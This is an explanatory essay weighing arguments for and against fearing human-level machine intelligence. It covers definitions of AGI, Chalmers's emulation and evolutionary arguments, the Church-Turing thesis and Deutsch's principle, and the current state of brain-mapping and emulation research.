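# Whether human-level machine intelligence is a reasonable fear: the arguments for and against

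## What "human-level machine intelligence" means and what people fear about it

Human-level machine intelligence means a machine that does the full range of human intellectual work at least as well as people do. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build one, and a few think someone already has. Most of the literature calls it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. The worry is older than the term, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) traces debate about how such machines would affect society back to at least 1950. It also reports that many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build one in the next decade.

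### Programs, neural networks and language models

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Turing (1950) gave a typical instruction: add the number in position 6809 of the machine's memory to the number in position 4302, and put the result back. Another kind of instruction sends the machine to a different place in the list if some position holds a zero, which lets a short program repeat the same steps thousands of times. Turing's larger point was that the same machine can play chess or work out wages if it is given a different program, so nobody has to build a new machine for each new job.

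In a conventional program, a person writes every rule. A neural network is also a program, but its behaviour depends on a very large table of numbers, called weights, that no person writes. A picture or a sentence enters the network as numbers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer of units, and the last layer gives the output. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The developers' software feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this process, often many millions of times.

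A large language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT was the first such chatbot that the general public could easily use. It could answer questions, write essays and rap lyrics, do students' homework and, as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* recounts, generate convincing peer reviews of scientific papers. Nobody wrote separate rules for each of these abilities, and nobody can fully explain where they came from. "We do not understand why we were successful," the linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen says in an article by Johnson for the University of California. Turing wanted his 1950 argument to cover such machines, which work even though their builders cannot satisfactorily describe how.

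### Narrow and general systems

A narrow system does only one kind of task. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 but could not play checkers, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes. The article also cites three prominent AI researchers who wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". Machines turned out to be able to master chess without other human intellectual abilities. AlphaFold, a more recent narrow system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper, rates it above the most capable scientists at that task.

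A general system handles many kinds of task, including ones its makers did not plan for. Generality comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) places a system that handles most domains of human thought one level below one that handles all of them. A language model that writes code, translates and explains tax rules with a single set of weights is more general than the chess computer Deep Blue, but may still be less general than a person.

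Breadth and skill can therefore vary independently, and Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework of 2023 grades systems on both. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarizes it, a "competent" general system performs as well as the median skilled adult (the 50th percentile) across most tasks. An "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The Go program AlphaGo is rated a virtuoso, but a narrow one. The chatbots of about 2024 are rated general but only "emerging", roughly on a par with an unskilled person.

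### Which people, which work, and whether the method counts

The term "human-level" doesn't specify which humans a machine must match. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing machines with a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The median member of that sample cannot read an X-ray or draft a merger agreement, so a machine could match the median without being able to do either. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, objects that employers hire specialists for most jobs rather than picking workers at random. A definition common in surveys of experts requires a machine to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this definition alongside a much stricter one, which requires a machine to equal or beat the best professionals at virtually all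 cognitive tasks.

Definitions also differ on which work counts. The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, so on a plain reading a machine may need to do physical work to qualify. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) leaves out motor skills and touch in order to measure only mental abilities. Turing also separated mental from physical abilities, and saw no reason to penalize a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions. A definition limited to desk work is easier to meet, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on which definition is used.

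A third dispute is over whether it matters how a machine gets its results. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, separate human-level intelligence, which is thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, which is thinking in the way people do. A machine might match human results by very different means, and a machine with a human-like design might not be very intelligent. Burnell and colleagues deliberately look only at what a system accomplishes. Subasioglu and Subasioglu think this is a mistake, partly because a test score reflects both the ability to work something out and earlier exposure to the material, so a high score may only show that the answers were in the training text.

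For someone deciding whether to be afraid, a machine's results surely matter more than its method, since a weapon is just as dangerous whatever method the machine used to design it. Prior exposure to similar problems still matters, though, because it affects what results to expect. If a system does well only on problems like those it has already encountered, its test scores will overstate what it can do in new situations.

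The habit of judging machines by results goes back to Turing, who thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a question about how well a machine could play a game. In the original game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes. It took longer than that, but Johnson reports that in a version of the test published by researchers at the University of California, San Diego in March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they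 did actual humans. Turing admitted that a machine might think well but differently from a person and fail the game for that reason, so losing is weak evidence that a machine can't think. A machine that wins has shown skill at conversation, which is much less than the full range of intellectual work.

### Chalmers's three levels and the trouble with "human"

The philosopher David Chalmers set out a useful series of terms in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is further still, say as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will soon be AI++. A critic can accept one of these steps and reject the next.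 Chalmers defends the first step partly on the grounds that the brain is itself a machine, which engineers could eventually reproduce. Genewein and colleagues instead describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, a comparison that at least refers to something people can observe.

As Chalmers acknowledges, the ladder assumes that there is such a thing as intelligence and that we can measure and compare it across systems. He also stipulates that a system's behaviour alone determines how intelligent it is, because a machine with apparently superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it had any inner life.

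Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "performs at the level of a human" has no definite reference point, because people differ enormously in ability, schooling, culture and available tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way to combine the scores. He adds that even a comparison with a fixed sample of people would not measure generality, because humans are not general either. They fail at large sums that are trivial for a machine, and they do well mostly at what their surroundings have prepared them for. He concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects on practical grounds that claims to have reached human level tend to succeed by "quietly choosing a favorable reference class".

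This objection seems right in theory, but it weakens the fear less than one might expect, because a sociological comparison is often the one people need. A firm deciding whether to replace its accountants can compare the machine with those accountants without using a universal standard. The objection does rule out treating "human-level" as a single line that a machine crosses on a single day.

The order of the rungs on Chalmers's ladder is also open to doubt. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* reports that the philosopher Susan Schneider rejects the common assumption that progress runs in a line from narrow systems through human level to superintelligence. She describes "savant" systems that surpass humans in some areas while remaining far below them in others. If she is right, a machine that is excellent at breaking into computer networks but very poor at most other things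 could do a great deal of harm without having a clear place on the ladder.

### A system that passes exams but cannot run a project

It is unclear whether a system counts as human-level if it can pass professional exams but loses track of a long job. Suppose a system passes the bar exam, the medical licensing exam and the accountancy exams, and its owners then ask it to move a hospital's records to new software, a six-month job. By the second week, it has forgotten which decisions the staff made and has started redoing finished work.

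Four academics at UC San Diego would probably count it as AGI. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models already qualify by reasonable standards. As Johnson describes their case, they look for tiers of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, and above it is an expert tier of gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. They point out that no individual human can do every cognitive task, and that critics expect more reliability from machines than they would from a colleague. The failed hospital project might count against "practical reasoning", but the expert tier in Johnson's account doesn't explicitly require months of sustained work.

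The system does not meet OpenAI's definition. Much valuable work consists of projects, and a system that needs someone to remind it what it did last week is not highly autonomous.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose scoring AI systems against the abilities of a well-educated adult. They divide those abilities into ten areas worth 10 per cent each, adapt the tests that psychologists use on people, and reserve the name AGI for a score of 100 per cent. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 57 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-4 two years earlier. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer systems have appeared since, so these figures illustrate the method better than they describe the present. The equal weighting is debatable, because a system that could not store new long-term memories could still score 90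 per cent.

Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies to the San Diego group that good performance on individual, often well-known tasks is not enough to show general intelligence, and that their claim depends on redefining AGI's historical meaning. The two sides could agree on everything the machine did at the hospital and still disagree about what to call it. Whether AGI has arrived is therefore a poor basis for fear until someone specifies what the machine has to do. A young lawyer worried about routine drafting work has reason to care about the machine that passes exams, while someone who fears that machines will pursue plans of their own over months should care much more about the hospital project.

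### What people fear, and the questions inside it

Chalmers lists the end of the human race, an arms race of warring machines and the power to destroy the planet among the possible dangers of superintelligence. Among the possible benefits, he lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty. Ordinary worries are often more personal, such as losing a livelihood or no longer being the most intelligent beings around. Turing suspected that the second worry was behind much of the resistance to the idea of intelligent machines. Judging any of these fears means working through the same questions.

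- **Can it happen?** A machine may be possible in principle, meaning that neither logic nor physics rules it out, and still be impossible in practice, because people cannot get the knowledge, data or resources to build it.
- **Is it happening?** A thing can be possible without anyone making headway towards it, so the record of computing needs its own examination.
- **When?** A danger two centuries off calls for a different response from one due in five years.
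- **What follows?** Much depends here on alignment, which is getting a system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend, and on whether machines that improve machines would set off a rapid rise in capability, an intelligence explosion.
- **How much fear fits?** Fear is fitting when its object really is dangerous and the fear is in proportion to the danger. It can be fitting and still do the frightened person no good.

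The answers have to be combined, a step people often skip. If someone puts the chance of arrival this century at, for illustration, 60 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe if it does arrive at 10 per cent, then the chance of catastrophe by that route is 6 per cent. That is far lower than the first figure might suggest, but still far higher than the risk anyone would accept on a flight. A firm "no" to the first question would therefore settle the matter, while a firm "yes" would still leave open how likely a catastrophe is.

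The words "optimist" and "pessimist" are ambiguous in this debate because they can describe a view about how soon human-level machines will arrive or about what will happen when they do. An engineer who expects such machines within five years and expects them to kill everyone is an optimist about arrival and a pessimist about outcome. When a newspaper calls an expert pessimistic about AI, it may mean that he expects disaster, or only that he thinks human-level machines are a long way off, even if he believes they would do a great deal of good.

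## The argument that brains are machines and so can be matched

The main argument that people could build a human-level machine starts from something that already does human intellectual work, the human brain. Chalmers calls it the emulation argument. An emulation, as he uses the word, is a close simulation: a model of the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce the approximate patterns of a person's behaviour. The argument runs:

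1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. Chalmers chose this period to be cautious, since enthusiasts such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil were predicting human-level machines within decades. A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent beings from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the machine. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise, and rejecting any of them raises its own problems.

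### Whether the brain is a machine

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Such a system need not be designed, made of metal or built from digital circuits. Hearts and kidneys are machines in this sense, and every other organ of the body, including the brain, appears to be one too.

The clearest way to deny this is to be a dualist, someone who thinks that the mind is more than the physical brain. But dualism blocks the argument only if the nonphysical part changes which neurons fire, so that people say and do things that the brain's physics alone would not produce, and if no artificial system could copy that influence. Chalmers has some sympathy with the belief that consciousness is nonphysical, but he sees little evidence for an influence of this kind. He concedes that the matter is not entirely settled while we know so little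 about the brain and consciousness. The philosopher J. R. Lucas reached a similar denial from a theorem in mathematical logic.

### Whether anyone could emulate it

Chalmers defends the second premise by arguing that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, so in principle it can emulate anything made of them. He also points to steady progress in understanding and simulating living systems, with no obvious limit. In practice, a model of the neurons and their connections might be enough, but brain mapping has a long way to go before anyone can test that on a human.

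The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus both argued that no computational machine could emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that the machine doesn't have to be computational. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that follow no algorithm, but he accepts that they are physical, so engineers might build devices that use them too. Dreyfus denied that the brain works by applying rules to symbols, which leaves room for systems that work in other ways, such as neural networks. Even if correct, then, these objections would rule out only some kinds of machine.

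However, if Penrose were right, decades of progress in ordinary computing would be very weak evidence of when anyone could build the required device, and the estimate of "within centuries" would lose much of its support.

Other critics have objected that matching the brain is too big a job. In one of the 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article, Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that the brain may be too complex for us to emulate in the time Chalmers allowed. Chalmers replied that he expects us to be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He added a second century for whatever structure inside neurons turns out to matter, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He fairly called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates", and doubling them would not contradict any evidence. Another commentator, Igor Aleksander, thought that designing a more-than-human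 intelligence would require complete knowledge of our own psychology. Chalmers answered that brute physical copying could produce a human-level machine first, and that researchers could then experiment on it to work out how it thinks.

### Whether an emulation would be intelligent

John Searle and Ned Block accept, at least for the sake of argument, that we might emulate a brain, but deny that the emulation would thereby have a mind. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on this, because he measures intelligence entirely by behaviour. Someone who agrees with Searle can therefore still accept the conclusion as Chalmers means it. For example, an emulated lawyer that could draft contracts would put other lawyers out of work even if it understood nothing.

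Three of the commentators feared that a machine would lack something else that human intelligence needs: understanding (Susan Greenfield), a body (Francis Heylighen) or a culture (Chris Nunn). Chalmers replies that engineers can supply these. They could put the emulation in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate its physical and social surroundings along with the brain. He admits that this may take more computing than emulating the brain alone.

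The third premise also establishes less than it may seem to, because Chalmers sets the bar at an average human, so an emulation of one ordinary person would qualify. Covering the full range of human intellectual work would require emulating a great many specialists or training the copies. That looks like a smaller problem than making the first emulation, but it is still an extra step.

### Turing machines and Deutsch's principle

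Whether a computer can simulate a brain depends on what computers can do in general, and on that question people often appeal to the Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed independently in the mid-1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives a common version, which says that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. An effective computation is one that a person could do by following fixed instructions without any insight, such as long division. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite list of instructions. Nobody can strictly prove the thesis, because "following fixed instructions" is an informal idea, but the evidence for it is good. The same encyclopedia's *Computation in Physical Systems* recounts that logicians who tried to make the idea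 precise in quite different ways were surprised to find that all their definitions picked out the same set of functions.

The Church-Turing thesis is about procedures, not brains or any other physical system. It also doesn't imply that a computer can answer every question that has a definite answer. Every computer program either stops eventually or runs for ever, but Turing proved that no Turing machine can determine which for every program. If some process in nature depended on a function that no Turing machine can compute, no ordinary computer could reproduce that process exactly, and the thesis would still be true.

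In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) takes the term "Church–Turing fallacy" from the philosopher Jack Copeland. The fallacy is to assume that the brain is a mechanism and conclude from the Church–Turing thesis that a Turing machine can simulate the mind. Piccinini finds it in an article by Paul and Patricia Churchland, who wrote that a computer with the right program and enough memory and time can compute "any rule-governed input–output function". But the halting problem is rule-governed, and no computer can solve it. Pigliucci (2013) also complains that defenders of strong AI cite the thesis as if it gave them a mathematical proof.

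A claim strong enough to cover brains has to be about physics. The physicist David Deutsch proposed one in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). His principle is that a universal computer, operating "by finite means", can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could really exist. A simulation is perfect if, with the system and the computer in two closed boxes, no experiment on their inputs and outputs could tell them apart, even statistically.

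Deutsch's principle is so strong that Turing machines do not satisfy it if the world obeys classical physics. A classical system, such as a swinging pendulum, can be in any of a continuous range of states, and a continuous range has more points than there are finite inputs to write on a tape. Deutsch therefore described a quantum computer and showed that, according to quantum theory, it could perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space, which roughly means one with a limited number of distinguishable states. This quantum computer can compute exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine.

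Deutsch wrote that the question of whether everything in nature is like that "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better. He considered the principle empirical, like the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it directly, since nobody can check that infinitely many programs all fail to simulate a given system, but it would have to be abandoned if a well-tested physical theory contradicted it. Deutsch found some support for it in the physics of black holes, which suggests that any region with a finite surface has only finitely many distinguishable states. But he saw nothing paradoxical in a physical system that computes what no Turing machine can. The principle is a conjecture that fits what physicists know, and critics such as Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reject it.

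Chalmers only needs an emulation to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. But Piccinini says that, on any demanding standard, it is far from true that computers can approximate every physical system. In a chaotic system, a minute error in the starting state grows until the simulation no longer resembles the real system, and no simulation can predict how a random process will turn out.

That is a serious objection to predicting what a particular brain will do, but a much weaker one to building a working brain. A weather model run a month ahead will get the rain on the 30th wrong but still produce believable weather. Likewise, an emulated accountant could have different ideas from the original and still be able to do accounts. Nobody can settle by argument how crude the model can be before it loses that ability. Deutsch's principle doesn't settle this either, or show that the simulation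 is practical, because a simulation can be possible in his sense and still need more computing than anyone will ever have.

### Whether the brain runs a program

Both sides of this debate tend to conflate the claims that the brain obeys physical law, that a computer can simulate it, and that it runs a program which someone could extract and copy. The first two can be true without the third. A stomach obeys physical law, and a computer can simulate digestion, but a stomach has no program to copy. Piccinini uses stomachs as his example of a mechanism that doesn't compute, in contrast to digital computers.

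He uses "computationalism" for the view that the brain is a kind of computer because computations inside it explain what the mind can do. He thinks this may well be true but that only neuroscience can establish it. Logic can't, and neither can the fact that computers simulate brains, since they also simulate storms. Stretching the word "computation" to cover every physical process doesn't help either, because the stomach would then compute as well, and the claim would no longer explain anything about minds in particular.

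The difference matters to anyone trying to build a copy of the brain. To move a spreadsheet to a new laptop, you copy the file and ignore the old laptop's chips, wiring and battery. If the mind is a program in that sense, engineers could ignore most of the brain's chemistry. If it isn't, they have to model whatever physical detail affects thinking, and they don't know in advance how fine that detail is. Modelling it could easily be thousands of times more expensive.

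The emulation argument doesn't require the mind to be a program. Proving that the brain is nothing like a digital computer therefore wouldn't refute it, and its supporters don't need to defend the claim that the mind is "just software."

### The argument from evolution

Chalmers's other argument is based on how the brain originated rather than how it works. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight or understanding. Human engineers have both, so they should be able to produce it too, and much faster. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. The comparison supports the claim that human-level machine intelligence is possible, but it gives less reason to expect it soon, since people had watched birds throughout history and did not fly an aeroplane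 until 1903.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of this argument. In one, engineers literally repeat the process: they run an artificial evolution on a computer, in which programs vary and the best survive, until something intelligent comes out. Shulman and Bostrom estimate what that would take. They start with the world's 10¹⁹ insects and give each of them the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous, for a total of 10²⁴. A further factor of ten covers all other animals. Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations in a very simple model and 1.2 million in an electrically realistic one, and there are both cruder and far more detailed models. They conclude that to replay a billion years of evolution in a single year, a computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second.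 (Multiplying out their own inputs gives about 10³⁴ for the cheapest case, so the lower figure looks too low.)

The supercomputer they used for comparison managed 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were then becoming ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years, and at that pace closing even the smallest version of the gap would take a century. Machines have become faster since 2012, but not nearly enough to change this.

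Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune systems, and a brain that makes an animal cleverer may still be selected against because it uses too much energy. A designer could select for intelligence alone. Shulman and Bostrom say this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, and that they have no good way to tell which. A range that wide can't support a prediction that anyone will evolve a human-level machine this century.

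The other version is less exact and harder to refute. If a blind process could find a design for intelligence, such designs can't be very hard to find, and clever engineers will probably find one by some method. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, this requires some optimism about engineers that evolution can't justify. Both versions also rest on the questionable assumption that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve.

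### Why our own existence is weak evidence

We can't infer from our own existence that intelligence is easy to produce, because of what is called an observation selection effect. Observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however unlikely that was, because there is nobody to notice on the planets where it didn't. They would find this whether intelligence evolved on most planets that have life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

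Some philosophers think our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily after all. They accept the self-indication assumption, a rule that says you should favour theories on which more observers exist, other things being equal. A universe in which intelligence evolves easily contains vastly more observers, so the rule favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to this. But Shulman and Bostrom show that someone who accepts the rule should still favour easy evolution even if the biological evidence were a trillion trillion to one against it. It seems unwise to rely heavily on a principle that makes the biological evidence almost irrelevant.

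Under the main rival, the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the set of all observers. Our existence is then no evidence of how hard intelligence was to evolve. But a selection effect guarantees only that the steps leading to us happened once, so similar developments elsewhere on the tree of life do count as evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses developed large nervous systems, memory and tool use separately from us. Crows and elephants also became clever along separate lines. A crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

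In a set of slides, Shulman lists three ways to read such cases. First, human-level intelligence may also be fairly easy to evolve. Second, the last step, from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human, may be the hard part. Third, the wormlike ancestor may have had an unusually lucky nervous system that later animals could easily build on, in which case all the clever animals benefited from the same luck.

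The timing of evolution helps to narrow down how many very improbable steps led to intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson considered people who have one hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error. Among those who succeed, he found, all the really hard locks take about the same time, whether the average wait would be ten hours or a million years, and the time left at the end is about as long. The Earth will probably remain habitable for somewhat more than a billion years. If that is roughly the usual gap between very improbable steps, there can't have been many of them. Hanson calculated that even with seven, only 21 per cent of the Earth-like planets that produced intelligence would have produced it as early as ours did. The same model makes it very unlikely that more than one such step has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

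Part of the evolutionary argument still holds. The evidence counts against the idea that intelligence required a long series of very improbable steps, and particularly against the idea that getting from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals was extremely difficult. But the first neurons may have been a fluke, or one improbable step may separate us from the apes. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolution should still make us more confident that human-level AI is feasible, which seems right if the increase is modest.

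Chalmers accepts that worries about complexity and selection effects leave the evolutionary argument in "a secondary role", with emulation in the primary one. That order makes sense because copying a brain doesn't require repeating the luck that produced it. Even if human intelligence arose on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, there are billions of working brains on this one to study.

### What "absent defeaters" takes away

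By "absent defeaters", Chalmers means that nothing keeps us from using a capacity we have. He anticipated the complaint that this qualification empties his conclusion, since almost anything will happen unless something stops it. He agrees that the conclusion would be nearly trivial if a defeater were anything that prevented the outcome. Under his narrower definition, the argument fails if we never acquire the capacity to emulate a brain, or if an emulation turns out not to behave intelligently, because neither counts as a defeater.

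This is a good reply, but the boundary between lacking the capacity and facing a defeater is less firm than it sounds. Suppose we learn exactly how to emulate a brain but find that running the emulation would take more electricity than the world can generate. We could say that we have the capacity and lack only the power, or that we never had the capacity. Chalmers admits in a footnote that one could classify a shortage of resources either way. If it counts as a defeater, his conclusion holds even if nobody ever builds the machine. The choice of word makes no difference to anyone deciding how worried to be. They need to know how likely such a machine is to exist, allowing for the chance of war, shortages and deliberate bans.

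The two arguments do establish that nobody knows of a barrier in principle. Anyone who insists that human-level machines are impossible has to hold that something nonphysical steers the brain, that no artificial device could reproduce the brain's physics, or that a machine that matched its behaviour perfectly would still fall short in some way that affects what the machine can do. Each of these could be true, but there is little evidence for any of them.

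The arguments don't specify how human-level AI would be built or exactly when, however. Chalmers mentions emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and writing the program by hand, doubts that the last will work, and leaves the choice open. When he published the article in 2010, he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He thought the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had yet come close to finding the right algorithms. Someone who accepted every premise of both arguments could still have expected human-level AI a century later than he did, since "within centuries" allows for that.

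## What it would take to copy a brain, and how far the work has got

Chalmers's emulation argument depends on people being able to emulate a human brain within the next few centuries. So far, nobody can fully emulate a worm with 300 neurons. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

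They use the word "emulation" more strictly than Chalmers does. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation has to match them for the same internal reasons. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that it wasn't there.

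To build an emulation, researchers have to record activity in a living brain, map the brain's structure after death, and then build and test a running model.

### Recording a living brain

A wiring diagram leaves out how strongly and how quickly one neuron affects another. Researchers need recordings of neural activity to set those values in a model, and more recordings to check whether the model behaves like the brain.

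The most productive method is calcium imaging. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons make a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron fires and calcium flows in. They then film the brain through a microscope. The larval zebrafish suits this well because it is transparent and has only about 100,000 neurons, and teams have filmed about 80 per cent of its brain at once. But they usually get only one to four frames a second, while a neuron can fire tens of times a second. In the worm *C. elegans*, they have recorded about half of the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as whole-brain only if it covers more than 90 per cent of the neurons simultaneously, and nobody has managed that at single-neuron resolution in any animal. A newer method, voltage imaging, is fast enough to catch individual firings. One team used it on roughly 25,000 to 33,000 zebrafish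 neurons at 200 frames a second, but presented data from only one fish.

Larger brains are much harder to record. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and the best recordings cover about a million of them, all near the surface, because brain tissue scatters light and the image is lost below a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. In humans, whose brains have about 86 billion neurons, researchers can't use the genetic methods, so they insert electrodes during brain surgery. One study of eight patients picked out 596 neurons in total and about 100 at a time, in sessions of 10 to 20 minutes.

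Zanichelli and colleagues describe a complete recording of a human brain at this resolution as "permanently out of reach". That is a strong claim about a field that has increased its rate of data collection about a hundredfold since 2008, but the obstacles they describe are physical, and more money would not remove them.

Their plan for large brains is therefore to learn from small animals how structure determines activity, and then to work out a human brain's activity from its structure alone. Nobody knows whether this will work. In the worm, Randi and colleagues stimulated individual neurons with light and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those predicted from the wiring diagram, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they aren't directly connected to.

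### Mapping a dead one

Mapping a brain destroys it, because technicians preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and follows each neuron from one slice to the next, and people then correct its mistakes. A nerve fibre one millimetre long can pass through 50,000 images, so even a very low error rate will break the traced path somewhere. The finished map of which neurons connect to which is called a connectome.

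Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. The worm's came out in 1986 after 15 years of work, much of it done with coloured pens on printed photographs. The adult fruit fly's covers about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. Proofreading it took 33 person-years. Several teams have imaged whole zebrafish larvae, but the proofreading continues. In the mouse, the largest densely mapped piece is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex.

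The largest mapped piece of human brain is also about one cubic millimetre. Surgeons removed it during an operation for epilepsy. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in it. By the first release of the data, people had fully proofread 104 of the cells.

Zanichelli and colleagues give that sample's share of the human brain as 0.00007 per cent in their text and 0.000001 per cent in a table. The text is right, because a human brain has a volume of around 1.2 to 1.4 litres, or 1.2 to 1.4 million cubic millimetres, so one cubic millimetre is 0.00007 to 0.00008 per cent of it. The figure in the table would imply a brain of 100 litres. It looks like the plain fraction, about one millionth, with a percentage sign added by mistake.

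Images of a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, enough to fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives. Compression has shrunk some brain images by a factor of 128, and if it worked as well on a human brain, about 20 million drives would be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that scanning a whole human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel.

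The cost of mapping each neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

The true cost could be much higher. A zebrafish larva packs its 100,000 neurons into 0.08 cubic millimetres, so a human brain has nearly 20 times as much tissue to scan for each neuron. Human neurons are also harder to trace. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting the tracing of each one in the epilepsy sample, compared with 19 minutes for a fly neuron. At that rate, proofreading a whole human brain would take 150 million people a year. The $100 also covers only a map of the wiring. Electron microscopes show very little about which molecules sit at each synapse, and those molecules affect how strongly it passes on a signal.

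The cost could also be much lower. The price has already fallen 165-fold, and the newest tracing software makes at least ten times fewer errors of some important kinds. Another method gives neurons distinctive combinations of proteins so that software can match up the pieces of a broken fibre. In a test on mouse tissue, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. The money would also have to be spent only once, since the owner of a working emulation could copy it like any other file. The figure of $8.6 trillion is a rough estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

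A map may not need to be perfect either. As many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and both still behave as worms do. Such differences matter a lot to someone who wants to preserve a particular person, but less to someone who only wants a machine that thinks as well as people do.

### Building a model that runs

The best evidence that a brain's wiring can predict much of what it does comes from the fruit fly. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fly's brain with more than 127,000 neurons, connected according to its connectome. Each model neuron is little more than a number that rises when signals arrive, decays over time, and triggers an outgoing signal when it reaches a threshold. The team adjusted only one number, which sets how strongly every synapse acts, until activity in the sugar-sensing neurons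 produced a realistic response in a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. Of the 164 predictions they compared with experiments, 91 per cent were correct.

This is impressive for such a crude model. But the tests focused on two well-studied circuits, for feeding and for cleaning the antennae. Also, unlike real neurons, the model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them.

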